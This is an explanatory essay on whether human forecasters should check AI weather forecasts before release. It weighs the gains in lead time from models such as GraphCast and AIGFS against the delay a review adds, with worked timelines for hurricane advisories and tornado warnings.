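# Human review of AI weather forecasts before release

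## What would it mean to check an AI weather forecast before release?

A machine-learning weather model has learned from decades of past weather data how the atmosphere evolves. A physics-based model, the kind that agencies have run on supercomputers since the 1960s, instead solves the equations of atmospheric physics. It needs an hour or more to produce a global ten-day forecast, while a machine-learning model can finish one in about a minute. Weather services have traditionally had a human forecaster review a model's output before it reaches the public, and the speed of the new models raises the question of whether they should keep doing so. The answer depends a good deal on wording, because people use "check" for several activities and "release" for several events.

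### From observation to public forecast

The forecast for a single town begins with observations from ground stations, weather balloons, radar and satellites. These leave large gaps, and some of them are wrong. Data assimilation deals with both problems by combining the observations with an earlier short-range forecast. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) describes automatic tools that flag unrepresentative readings, interpolate between the good ones and blend them with the earlier forecast's fields. The result is the analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state at every point of a grid. The model then starts from the analysis and computes how the atmosphere will change.

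The model's output still needs work before it is a forecast for the town. One grid value may have to represent both a valley and the hill above it. Automatic post-processing reduces such errors using statistics of past ones. If a model has run too warm at one place at a certain hour, the software subtracts the bias. The meteorologist Cliff Mass describes the method in a blog post critical of the US National Weather Service (Mass (2018), in *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1*). He adds that private firms use systems that combine many models and give more weight to those with better records.

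The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, says its meteorologists then compare its own models with those of other centres and with the latest observations. They also look at ensembles, which are sets of forecasts started from slightly different conditions, to see how much the outcomes differ. If unexpected cloud keeps an afternoon cool, a forecaster may work out that fog will form overnight and so change the forecast. Old empirical rules help in marginal cases, such as whether rain or snow will fall.

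Agencies differ in what they do next. When Mass wrote, American forecasters edited seven-day maps by hand, and a program turned the maps into sentences. At the Met Office, people draft the sentences themselves for nearly 300 text products, according to Bell in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data*.

A machine-learning model replaces the model run and leaves the rest of this chain where it was. Hendrik Tolman, an adviser on modelling at the National Weather Service, makes the point in Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can’t Replace Humans—Yet* (2024): somebody still has to collect the data, prepare it for the model and translate the result for the public. So a one-minute model run does not mean a forecast one minute after the observations. (How long the whole chain takes is a matter of timetables, which the next section works through.)

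### How GraphCast makes a forecast

*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind and Google Research. GraphCast divides the globe into a grid of just over a million points, spaced 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude apart, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. Each point has 227 values. Five describe the surface (temperature, two components of wind, pressure and precipitation), and the rest give six quantities, such as humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere.

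GraphCast takes two of these global states as input, the present one and the one from six hours earlier. A single state would not show which way things are moving. The program predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction and the present state to predict the state at twelve hours. Forty of these steps produce a ten-day forecast.

Each pass uses a neural network with 36.7 million adjustable parameters. The network maps the grid onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 nodes, sends information between the nodes through sixteen layers, and maps the result back to the grid as a change to add to the latest state. The mesh has both long and short links, so a disturbance on one side of an ocean can influence the other side in a few steps.

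The network learned all this from ERA5, an archive of past weather states reconstructed by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Lam's team used 39 years of it, from 1979 to 2017. During training, the network made predictions, and software made small adjustments to its parameters to reduce the average squared difference between those predictions and the archived states. Training began with single six-hour steps and worked up to twelve in a row, or three days. It took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. The trained network could then produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

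Training a model to minimise squared error favours forecasts that average the possible outcomes. If the data leave a storm wind of 30 metres per second and a calm equally likely at some harbour, a forecast of either 30 or zero has an expected squared error of 450, while a forecast of 15 has 225. Training therefore favours 15, although neither outcome has that wind speed. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this blurring at longer lead times (the lead time is the interval between a forecast's issue and the weather it describes), and place GraphCast's output somewhere between a single forecast and the average of an ensemble.

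The main test of GraphCast compared it with HRES, ECMWF's leading physics-based model for single forecasts. The team scored both on the weather of 2018, using 1,380 targets that covered 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90% of them. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere, and excluding the top two levels raised GraphCast's share to 99.7%. Blurring a forecast improves its score under this method, so the team also blurred both models' output to minimize each one's error, and GraphCast still had the smaller error on 88% of targets. The team made no claim about rain and wrote that their approach "should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional weather forecasting methods".

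ECMWF has since built its own machine-learning model, AIFS, and the US agency NOAA has a version of GraphCast that starts from the analysis of its Global Forecast System. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) adapts the same model to Canada's analysis. Google DeepMind's later GenCast addresses the problem of the single blurred answer by drawing on 50 or more predictions, according to Popular Science's *Weather forecasting improves with AI, but we still need humans*.

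### Which check, and which release?

The 90% figure comes from verification, which in meteorology means scoring forecasts against what happened. Verification measures how good a model has been on average, but it can't stop any particular bad forecast because it is done after the weather has occurred.

An agency that wants assurance earlier can test a model before relying on it. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* describes the usual method, the "parallel suite", in which the new system runs beside the existing one and staff compare the two before the new one goes live. This is pre-operational evaluation, which passes or fails a model as a whole. A later section covers how agencies do it.

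Forecaster review is narrower than model evaluation. A person examines one forecast before release and can change or withhold it. A model that passes every evaluation can still be wrong about Thursday's weather, and only a check of Thursday's forecast could catch that error in time.

The usual terms hide these differences. *The human intelligence behind the forecast*, a marketing page from the American firm The Weather Company, credits the firm's AI models with "rigorous validation". The Met Office says that its meteorologists validate model output. Both could truthfully claim that someone has checked, but the company seems to mean that it tests its models, and the Met Office that a forecaster judges the output while looking at the day's charts.

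"Release" is just as vague. Raw model output is data that an organisation publishes or passes on without a forecaster's changes. Scientific American reports that ECMWF did this with GraphCast, putting its forecasts on the centre's website beside those of other experimental models. An automatic forecast in an app has been post-processed and given a town's name and a weather icon, and perhaps no person has seen it. An official forecast or warning is issued by an agency in its own name, and the agency takes responsibility for it. A single model run can feed all three, and someone reading a forecast on a phone may not know which kind it is.

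Suppose that on a Saturday a machine-learning model shows a severe windstorm reaching the coast on Thursday, five days away.

ECMWF's website shows the storm as a tight swirl of pressure lines on an experimental chart. Hardly anyone wants a forecaster to approve each chart like this. People might reasonably argue about evaluation, meaning whether the model has had enough testing to appear there and whether the page labels it as experimental.

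A weather app might show a single storm as "very windy, Thursday" in separate forecasts for several thousand towns. No forecaster can read them all at every update. A forecaster could instead look at the storm as a whole and raise or lower the predicted wind along a stretch of coast. Whether that is worth delaying the release depends on how often such changes turn out to be right.

An official warning is a single decision that ferry operators and schools are waiting for. If forecasters have 120 hours before the danger arrives, a two-hour review takes less than 2% of that time. Delay is therefore a weak objection to review in this case, and opponents would have to argue that forecasters would make the warning worse. For a tornado fifteen minutes away, a two-hour review would make the warning useless.

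A person can consistently want forecasters to review the warning and accept evaluation for the chart. Much of the apparent disagreement about "checking AI forecasts" comes from people thinking of different combinations of product and check.

### The case for review and the case against

Some disagreement remains, mainly about official forecasts. One side holds that an agency must not issue a forecast that no person has judged. Andrew Tupper, chief of early warning services at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, comes close to this view in the Fiji Sun's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026). He says that "you can't take AI to court" and that the WMO does not want advice flowing to the public "without any human supervision". He also doubts that AI can detect junk input data.

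AI weather models are excellent on average, but the average mostly reflects ordinary days. An agency exists largely for the other days, which have the fewest examples in the training data. Stuart and colleagues make this point about extreme events, and conclude that forecasters must keep the skill to recognise unrealistic output. They also contend that automation is never self-sufficient, because people have to step in when a computer's picture of the world drifts from reality. If nobody looks at a forecast before release, nobody can step in, and the agency puts its name to a judgement that no one made. Tech Monitor reports that Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's Chief AI Officer, also sees a continuing need for people to interpret unprecedented events and validate results.

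Public trust is also relevant, but the evidence is indirect. In the survey behind the Met Office article, around 80% of respondents said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, but only around 40% said the same of AI forecasts. The survey compared types of model, so it doesn't show that a forecaster's approval would close the gap.

None of these people quite demands that a forecaster approve every forecast. Tupper uses the word "supervision", which could mean much less. Ramsdale, at the Met Office, calls human intervention vital in *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, but in the same passage wants forecasters to concentrate on hazards that software has highlighted.

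The opposing view is that review uses up the time the model saves and may make the forecast worse. A private firm made the delay argument most plainly, eight years before GraphCast. Rose, Eck and colleagues (2015), in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*, reported that human editing had added at least two hours to the firm's production line. The firm redesigned the line to give forecasters "0 seconds" to validate and tune the guidance (model output that forecasters work from), so new forecasts went straight out. Forecasters instead drew polygons on a map and attached instructions, such as limits on forecast values, which the software applied whenever a customer requested a forecast. The firm called this a human "over the loop" instead of "in the loop". It is not forecaster review as defined above, because no forecast waits for a forecaster.

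Mass says the National Weather Service's own statistics show that an automatic blend of models predicted temperature as well as or better than the agency's forecasters out to seven days. He argues that hours of map editing therefore improved forecasts little and took time from warnings and from work on the next few hours. He also points out that nobody can edit every member of an ensemble, so hand correction suits a style of forecasting that is becoming obsolete. His figures are also averages, and they cover temperature and rainfall, so they don't refute the reviewers' argument about rare events.

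A reviewer can also reject a useful signal. In May 2024 an AI model called Nadocast gave a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes near Pittsburgh. National Weather Service forecasters looked at the underlying data, saw nothing worrying and dismissed the forecast. Three tornadoes followed on May 11, and six more after another small signal a week later, according to Morrison in *AI is improving Pittsburgh's tornado forecasting, but its full potential isn't clear*. Two hits at such low odds can't establish that the model was right in general, but they do show that withholding a forecast can deprive people of a useful warning.

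The argument that human review delays forecasts is mostly implied for machine-learning weather models. Rose's team and Mass were writing about older systems. Scientific American compares the few minutes an AI model needs with the two to three hours a physics-based one takes, but draws no conclusion about the forecaster's share of the time. The Weather Company now complains of "slow, human-in-the-loop processes" at its competitors, but it is advertising the alternative. Still, a faster model makes editing a larger share of the wait. Two hours of editing is a nuisance after a one-hour model run, but after a one-minute run it is nearly the whole wait from analysis to publication.

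Even critics of review want to keep human forecasters involved. Rose and colleagues considered full automation and rejected it because they believed that people still improved forecasts up to about 60 hours ahead, especially of rain and unusual weather. Mass wants forecasters to step in on the rare occasions when the automatic system fails. Defenders of review want a person to look at each forecast before it goes out, whereas these critics would have forecasters supervise the system while it releases forecasts without waiting for them. A supervisor then has to catch up with a forecast that is already public. One forecaster in the Weather Company's staff survey said that it could take half an hour to see how a new model run had changed the forecast that customers were already receiving.

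## How much warning time does an AI model gain, and how much would a human check cost?

A machine-learning weather model can give people more warning in two ways. It can lower latency, the delay between the observations and users receiving a forecast based on them. It can also extend the useful range, so that its three-day forecast is as accurate as an older model's two-day forecast. Only the lower latency comes from the model running faster. A model that took six hours to run could still have a longer useful range, and a half-hour review would reduce that gain by only half an hour.

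### An extra day of range

The largest claims are about how far ahead AI models can forecast. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), an August announcement that accompanied a paper in Nature, reports that the company's cyclone model gains more than 24 hours over other leading models in predicting a storm's track, intensity and wind structure. The company tested the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, and estimates that forecasting normally takes about a decade to improve that much. NOAA claims a similar gain for AIGEFS, its machine-learning ensemble. In early results, AIGEFS extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the agency's physics-based ensemble, according to ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

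If an AI model can forecast a day further ahead with the same accuracy, whether people get an extra day of warning depends on how the agency decides when to warn. An agency that warns a coast as soon as the expected error in a storm's track falls below 100 kilometres can warn a day sooner. If the agency always warns 48 hours ahead, its warning will be more accurate but come no earlier.

DeepMind also measured its gain against other models, but the public mostly hears from forecasters, who combine several models. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the gap between DeepMind's model and the official hurricane forecast was much smaller in the Atlantic in 2025, although the model is leading again this year. The extra day is probably more reliable for a storm's track than for its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested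 two AI ensembles on the storms of 2025. GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at predicting the track of 78% of storms, but both AI ensembles predicted winds that were too weak.

### Where the hours go

Latency is a sum of five parts:

latency = wait for observations + data assimilation + model run + dissemination + forecaster review

A machine-learning model shortens only the model run, so the other four parts limit the gain. At ECMWF, those four parts take up nearly all the time.

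ECMWF makes four forecasts a day, each starting from an analysis of the atmosphere's state at 00, 06, 12 or 18 UTC (London time in winter). On the timetable ECMWF last revised in May 2026, the 00 UTC analysis goes out at 05:40. The first output of AIFS Single, which makes one forecast instead of an ensemble, follows at 05:45. So 340 of the 345 minutes between 00 UTC and that first output pass before the analysis goes out. AIFS can't avoid this wait, because ECMWF starts it from the same operational analysis. These are delivery times, and ECMWF's computers may finish somewhat earlier.

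Although the AI model runs in one minute, customers on the standard schedule don't receive AIFS any sooner than the physics-based model, either. ECMWF deliberately sends both at the same times. Both ensembles begin to arrive at 06:40 and reach day 15 at 07:40. Cyclone tracks from AIFS Single and the physics-based model both arrive at 06:55, according to ECMWF's *AIFS forecast*.

The schedule leaves time for a review. AIFS Single's fifteen-day forecast arrives in pieces over 109 minutes, from 05:45 to 07:34. Given GraphCast's speed, AIFS presumably needs far less time than that, and the spacing follows the physics-based model's timetable. A forecaster with immediate access could spend half an hour reviewing the later days of the forecast without delaying anyone on the standard schedule.

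Some users get the output sooner. ECMWF releases AIFS's free, open data as soon as the model produces them. Since March 2024 it has also offered "pre-schedule delivery", which sends each file to eligible paying users once it is ready. ECMWF's *Minutes matter* adds that member states and some commercial users receive products immediately, and that the centre releases key tropical cyclone products to everyone at once because minutes count in an emergency. These routes remove the wait that the timetable adds, but users still have to wait for the analysis.

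Weather agencies already accept some delay in exchange for other benefits. After ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in 2026, a user on its forum reported that the ensemble forecast was starting to arrive about 20 minutes later than before. ECMWF's *Pre-schedule delivery updates after IFS Cycle 50r1 implementation* attributes the longer run time to new parameters and observations. The reported delay is two-thirds the length of a half-hour human review.

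Forecasting centres can recover such time through better organisation, without a machine-learning model, as two changes at ECMWF show. In June 2004 ECMWF rearranged its data assimilation so that its easternmost members would have the 00 UTC products before the end of the working day, according to *Early-delivery Suite*. It later brought the release of its ensemble forecasts forward by 40 minutes, as *Ensemble forecasts disseminated 40 minutes earlier* reports.

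In the United States, the model run accounts for a larger share of the total time. Jacob Carley, who heads an engineering branch at the National Weather Service's modelling centre, says in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) that the physics-based global models take about two and a half hours. AIGFS, the machine-learning model that the National Weather Service put into operation on December 17, 2025, takes about 40 minutes, saving roughly 110 minutes per run.

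Forty minutes is still a long time for a descendant of GraphCast, partly because of the hardware. Carley says that AIGFS runs on one or two nodes (a node is one computer within the supercomputer), while the physics-based model uses as many as 200. He also says that NOAA plans to move AIGFS from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which such models were designed to use. NOAA seems to have taken much of the benefit as lower cost. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that a 16-day AIGFS forecast needs 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. An expert interviewed by Texas A&M about GenCast also considered cost a bigger advantage than speed.

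In its launch announcement, NOAA promised faster delivery to both meteorologists and the public. But Carley told WVTF that the agency had no plans to run the models more than four times a day, and that a faster run would give forecasters more time with the data. By his account, the saved time is partly for review.

### The hurricane forecaster's three hours

Whether a faster run helps a forecaster depends on when the forecast is due. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed cycle that the US National Hurricane Center follows. In a cycle that nominally starts at 12 UTC, the center issues its official forecast in an advisory at 15 UTC. NOAA's main physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), doesn't finish its 12 UTC run until about 16 UTC, roughly an hour too late.

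The center calls a model "early" if its output is available during the cycle and "late" if it isn't. The GFS is late, like nearly all the elaborate physics-based models, but forecasters can use an adjusted version of its previous run, which started at 06 UTC. Software smooths that run's predicted track, then shifts the forecast so that its six-hour prediction matches the storm's observed position and strength at 12 UTC. If the old run had the storm 20 nautical miles too far west at 12 UTC, the shifted version starts 20 nautical miles further east. The result counts as an early model. If the 06 UTC run is missing, the software can use the one from 00 UTC, but nothing more than twelve hours old.

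Shifting the earlier run corrects the storm's position but doesn't update the surrounding atmosphere. If observations at 12 UTC show that a ridge of high pressure to the north has weakened, the shifted 06 UTC run still steers the storm as if the ridge were at its earlier strength. A new run could account for the change, so a machine-learning model would be useful here if it could finish a 12 UTC run before 15 UTC.

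It looks as if one could. If the GFS takes two and a half hours and finishes at about 16:00, it must start at about 13:30. A 40-minute run from the same analysis would end at about 14:10, leaving 50 minutes before the advisory. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the time taken to deliver the output would reduce the margin. ECMWF's AIFS can't meet the same deadline on its standard schedule, however fast it runs, as the times for a 12 UTC start show:

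| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The Hurricane Center's cycle begins |
| about 13:30 | The GFS run starts (calculated) |
| about 14:10 | A 40-minute AI run from the same analysis would end (calculated) |
| 15:00 | The Hurricane Center issues its advisory |
| about 16:00 | The GFS run is complete |
| 17:40 | ECMWF sends its analysis |
| 17:45 | ECMWF sends the first AIFS output |
| 18:00 | The Hurricane Center's next cycle begins |
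| 18:55 | ECMWF sends cyclone tracks from its AI and physics-based models |
| 21:00 | The Hurricane Center issues its next advisory |

A faster run therefore helps only if it arrives in time for an earlier advisory. If the GFS run finished half an hour sooner, it would still be too late to improve the 15 UTC advisory. If it finished 110 minutes sooner, forecasters would have a run six hours fresher than the one they use now. Review time matters in the same way. A forecaster who receives the AI run at 14:10 can study it for half an hour without delaying the forecast, because nothing goes out before 15:00. With a review of an hour and a half, the run would miss that advisory and be delayed by a whole cycle.

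The center's forecasters issue a special advisory between the regular ones when a storm changes unexpectedly or a coast needs a new watch or warning.

The machine-learning models have not yet delivered this benefit reliably. The center first used them in live forecasting in 2025, and Cangialosi and colleagues report that some were not consistently available in time. DeepMind's model did well that year, but apparently not because it was quick. The center's code for it, GDMI, ends in the same letter as the codes for shifted models (GFSI is the shifted GFS), which suggests that forecasters were mostly looking at its previous run. If so, it was accurate despite a start six hours out of date.

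Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center seem to want to use the models' speed to simulate more possible outcomes for each storm. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that fast models may soon supply thousands of them, which would give a better estimate of the risk. DeepMind has increased its predictions per cyclone from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. An agency that uses its saved computing time for extra predictions learns more about unlikely disasters, but it doesn't release its forecast any earlier. Hogsett also insists on keeping experts involved, since someone has to interpret the output.

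### What a half-hour review costs

Thirty minutes is 0.4% of a five-day lead and about 2% of the extra day that DeepMind claims.

The Hurricane Center's full forecast cycle takes three hours, or 12.5% of that extra day. The cycle took three hours before machine-learning models existed, so if the center spends the same time on the newer model's output as on the older one's, the public still receives the whole extra day. To add another three hours of warning, the center would have to abolish the entire cycle, including the parts in which people and software locate the storm and collect the guidance.

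Averages like these can also understate the harm a review delay does, because people act at particular times. Suppose a ferry company decides at 16:00 whether to cancel the next morning's sailings, and a new forecast is ready at 15:50. A half-hour review takes only a small part of the lead time, but it holds the forecast until 16:20, so the company has to decide using yesterday's. An agency that knows about the 16:00 decision can plan around it, but it can't know when every user has to decide.

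With less notice the share rises quickly. Half an hour is 8% of a six-hour lead and half of a one-hour lead.

### When would review be worth it?

Delay is only one of the costs. A reviewer can also damage a good forecast, as the forecasters near Pittsburgh may have done when they dismissed the tornado signal. Here is a rough test that takes both into account. It is an illustration and not any agency's rule, and its numbers are invented. Review pays when

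(share of forecasts that are seriously wrong) × (share of those that the forecaster catches) × (harm averted by each catch)

is greater than

(harm from good forecasts that the forecaster spoils) + (cost of the delay),

with both sides averaged over all the forecasts that the forecaster reviews.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 wind forecasts for a large harbour, 1%, or ten, are seriously wrong. A forecaster catches five of them, preventing £1 million of damage each time, or £5 million in total. The forecaster also spoils 2% of the 990 good forecasts, or about twenty, and each of these costs £100,000 in needless closures. The net benefit is £3 million, or £3,000 per forecast, before counting the cost of delay. If an hour's delay costs the harbour £1,000, a review of up to three hours is worthwhile.

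The result is quite sensitive to the forecaster's judgement. Even with an instant review, spoiling one good forecast in twenty instead of one in fifty would raise the damage to about £5 million and cancel the benefit. Catching only two of the ten bad forecasts while spoiling twenty good ones would also cancel it.

Whether a human check is worth its cost also depends on how much harm an error would cause. For a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in a small town, catching an error might prevent £100 of harm. Catching five errors in 1,000 forecasts would then be worth £500, which wouldn't pay for the forecaster's time.

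Reviewing only the suspicious forecasts may bring a larger net benefit than reviewing them all. Suppose software flags 100 of the 1,000 harbour forecasts, including eight of the ten bad ones. A forecaster who catches half of those eight prevents £4 million of damage. The forecaster also reviews 92 good forecasts and, at the same 2% rate, makes about two of them worse, at a cost of £200,000. The net benefit rises from £3 million to £3.8 million, and nine-tenths of the forecasts go out without delay. This depends on the software's ability to spot suspicious forecasts, and it might miss one that is wrong in an unfamiliar way.

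The test treats each forecast separately, which is a simplification. A fault in a model may spoil a thousand local forecasts at once, and a single forecaster who notices it can correct them all, which is worth far more than correcting one forecast.

### Forecasts straight from observations

The argument about delay would be stronger without the long wait before the model run. Most AI weather models still start from an analysis, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes, so they have to wait for data assimilation. Several groups are trying to remove this step with models that learn from past observations to predict the weather directly from new ones.

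ECMWF is working on such a system, called AI-DOP ("direct observation prediction"). *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes a neural network that takes in readings from satellites and conventional instruments and predicts their future readings. It can also predict wind or temperature at places with no instrument, using relationships it has learned between satellite and conventional readings. Pinnington expects lower latency and faster access to warnings.

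The time saved is limited because the observations still have to be made and sent. *HealDA* (2026) presents a related system that still makes an analysis, but does so with a neural network in under one second on a single graphics chip. The network uses observations from 21 hours before the analysis time to three hours after it. Its analysis for 00 UTC therefore can't be ready before 03:00, against 05:40 on ECMWF's timetable, a gain of at most two hours and 40 minutes. At the Hurricane Center, a 12 UTC analysis from this system would arrive no earlier than 15:00, just as the advisory was going out. A shorter window would make the analysis available sooner, but it would be based on fewer observations.

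Accuracy is the more serious problem. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) cites benchmarks in which the analyses from leading neural systems had errors about as large as those of an operational forecast 36 hours ahead. Saving three hours would not make up for starting a forecast with that much error.

Newer systems may have closed much of this gap. *Huracan* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, claims that using only observations, its system achieves accuracy comparable to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that the ObsCast system matched or beat the main operational systems over Europe and the contiguous United States for the first 18 hours. Both results come from the systems' own developers. Eighteen hours is a short range, but an hour's delay matters most for forecasts that short.

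If direct forecasting succeeds, review will make up a larger share of latency. A half-hour review added to the present 345 minutes at ECMWF would be 8% of the total. With a three-hour wait for observations and five minutes for everything else, it would be 14%. If the wait for observations fell to 30 minutes, it would be nearly half. Its larger share would make review the most obvious place left to save time, but it would still delay the forecast by the same 30 minutes, or 0.4% of a five-day lead.

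Reviewers also have more to worry about with these systems, because there is no data assimilation to help expose a broken sensor. The neural network has to learn to ignore bad readings itself, which makes Tupper's doubt about whether AI can recognise junk data more serious. Existing direct systems also give no estimate of their own uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), which proposes a way to add one. Without that estimate, a forecaster lacks one of the usual signs that a forecast deserves a closer look.

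### Releasing first and reviewing afterwards

Rose's team and Mass would avoid the delay by having forecasters supervise forecasts that are already public. In the test above, the harm from delay would then fall to zero, but the review would also avert less harm, because some people would act before the correction came and others would never see it.

Corrections can disrupt planning even when they reach everyone. Cangialosi and colleagues point out that forecasts give people a more stable basis for planning when they change less from one cycle to the next. An agency that publishes raw model output and then edits it adds another change whenever the forecaster disagrees with the model.

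The advantage of reviewing a forecast after release depends on the lead time. Five days before a storm, few people do anything irreversible in the first half hour, so a correction at 06:15 is nearly as good as a review finished before release. But waiting until 06:15 to release the forecast also does almost no harm at that range. Reviewing afterwards has a clearer advantage six or twelve hours ahead, when an airport can use the early forecast to call in staff and still has time to send them home if the review changes the forecast.

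When the product is an official warning, forecasters in national weather services can use ECMWF's cyclone data immediately, and only the warning waits for their judgement.

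## What changes when the warning is only minutes ahead?

A half-hour review would last longer than almost any tornado warning. In the United States, a forecaster at a local National Weather Service office issues the warning after someone sights a tornado or radar shows signs of one (Congressional Research Service, *Tornadoes*, 2025). The service's director, Graham (2026), told emergency managers that it issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, along with 5,230 for flash floods and 23,434 for severe thunderstorms.

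Forecasters already make these decisions, so today's lead times reflect the time they spend on them. An AI system that warned the public on its own could save some of that time, but requiring a forecaster to check its warnings first would use up the time saved.

### How much lead time is there to lose?

The Weather Service's official goals for tornado warnings are an average lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false-alarm rate of at most 71%, according to Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. The false-alarm goal allows about seven in ten warnings to be for tornadoes that never come. As of 2022, when the data end, the service had not met the lead-time goal since 2011 but had met the false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years.

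Bewley and colleagues found that since 2017 the official average lead time for tornado warnings has been 0.85 minutes, or 12%, longer than the average time from warning to touchdown. That implies an official average of roughly 7.9 minutes and an average of roughly 7.1 minutes to touchdown. The official average was 15 minutes in 2011 and nine in 2016, according to Claims Journal's *Tornado Warning Times Decline Everywhere but Kansas* (2017).

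The two figures differ because the service splits each tornado's path into one-minute segments and averages the lead time over all of them. A warning issued after touchdown can still count as several minutes' notice for places further along the path. In December 2022, a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth area stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. The lead time to touchdown was zero, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. People along the last nine minutes of the path had some warning, but if a review had delayed it by five minutes, only those along the last four would have had any.

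Both averages count a tornado without a warning as zero, so they understate the notice people get when a warning does come in time. In 2015 forecasters warned ahead of 58% of tornadoes. If the share is now about 60%, an average of seven minutes over all tornadoes means about twelve minutes for those with advance warning. The table shows what an added review would do to these figures, on the simplifying assumption that every advance warning comes exactly twelve minutes ahead:

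| Added review | Lead time when there is advance warning | Average over all tornadoes | Lead time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 42% |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 83% |

Lead times vary, and a delay for review does the most harm when they are shortest. If a warning would have gone out four minutes before the hazardous weather arrived, a five-minute review makes it a minute late.

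Warnings for the strongest tornadoes leave more time for review. Since 2008, the service has met its goal of a 13-minute lead for tornadoes rated EF3 or higher on the six-step damage scale. These tornadoes do the most harm, but they make up only about 44 of the 1,400 the service records in an average year. A two-minute review would take about 15% of a 13-minute lead.

Other parts of the process take minutes too. NOAA's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets a target of sending out a finished warning in under 15 seconds, but a weather radar takes four to five minutes to scan a storm. A newer design, phased-array radar, could scan it in less than one minute, according to the same document. New radars might therefore save about as much time as a short review would take.

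A reviewer who is cautious about false alarms can also shorten lead times. Detection rates and lead times both fell after 2011, while false alarms fell slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before warning, to avoid false alarms, which would have delayed warnings. A review that only allows a forecaster to withhold an automatic warning would probably also reduce detections, lead times and false alarms.

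Flash floods usually leave more time for review, because the rain has to fall and run off before a stream rises. If the water takes an hour to reach a village, a five-minute review uses 8% of that time. With severe thunderstorms, the difficulty is that there are nearly eight times as many warnings as for tornadoes, so a forecaster who spends five minutes on one storm may be neglecting four others.

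### How an AI nowcast is made

A nowcast is a forecast for a few minutes to a few hours ahead. The simplest kind uses the latest radar maps to work out which way the rain is moving, then shifts the rain in that direction. This works until a storm grows, splits or dies. A neural network can learn to predict some of those changes from years of radar images.

The best-known example is from 2021, when researchers at DeepMind and the Met Office published *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*. Their network used the past 20 minutes of British radar maps to generate maps for the next 90. To avoid the kind of blurring seen in GraphCast's forecasts, the team trained it alongside two other networks that scored how closely its output resembled real radar sequences. More than 50 expert meteorologists ranked its nowcasts above those of two rival methods for accuracy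 and usefulness in 89% of cases.

Those experts judged finished nowcasts and didn't try to correct them under time pressure, so the study can't show whether review would have improved them. It also dealt with rain, and forecasting a tornado is a different problem.

American forecasters have tested ProbSevere, a NOAA model whose output is closer to a warning. It finds storms in radar images and combines radar, satellite and short-range model data to estimate each storm's chance of producing severe weather. It updates about every two minutes, so two newer updates would arrive before a forecaster could finish a five-minute review of one. The forecaster would have to follow the storm instead, and step in when the model's output looked wrong.

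### What happened when forecasters worked with the software

*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes trials of this arrangement at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed. For three weeks each spring from 2014 to 2017, small groups of Weather Service forecasters worked on live storms and on recorded ones replayed as if live. The trials had 30 forecaster places, three of them filled by people returning for a second year. Emergency managers joined from 2015 and used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens.

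For each storm, a forecaster outlined the dangerous area, set its speed and direction, estimated how the probability of severe weather would change, and wrote a short discussion. Software then projected the area forward along the storm's path. From 2015 the forecasters could divide this work with automation in four ways:

- do everything by hand;
- draw the area themselves and accept some of the software's other values;
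- let the software draw and move the area, but change other values;
- leave the whole forecast to the software.

Forecasters, not the researchers, chose among these conditions for each storm, and the tools changed every year. The trials are therefore better evidence of what forecasters found useful than of what made them more accurate.

In 2014 forecasters took 30 seconds to two minutes to create a forecast. In the later trials, updates were generally quicker than new forecasts. In 2016, when forecasters were using more automation, creating a forecast took about a minute longer than in the other years. Karstens and colleagues suspect that the tools caused the delay. Forecasters had to choose a probability threshold for the edge of each warning and attach a confidence label that was hard to match to their probabilities, and the software didn't save their changes to areas it had drawn. After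 the team fixed these problems in 2017, the times fell again. A minute is about 8% of a twelve-minute lead time, so a badly designed screen can delay a warning as much as a brief review does.

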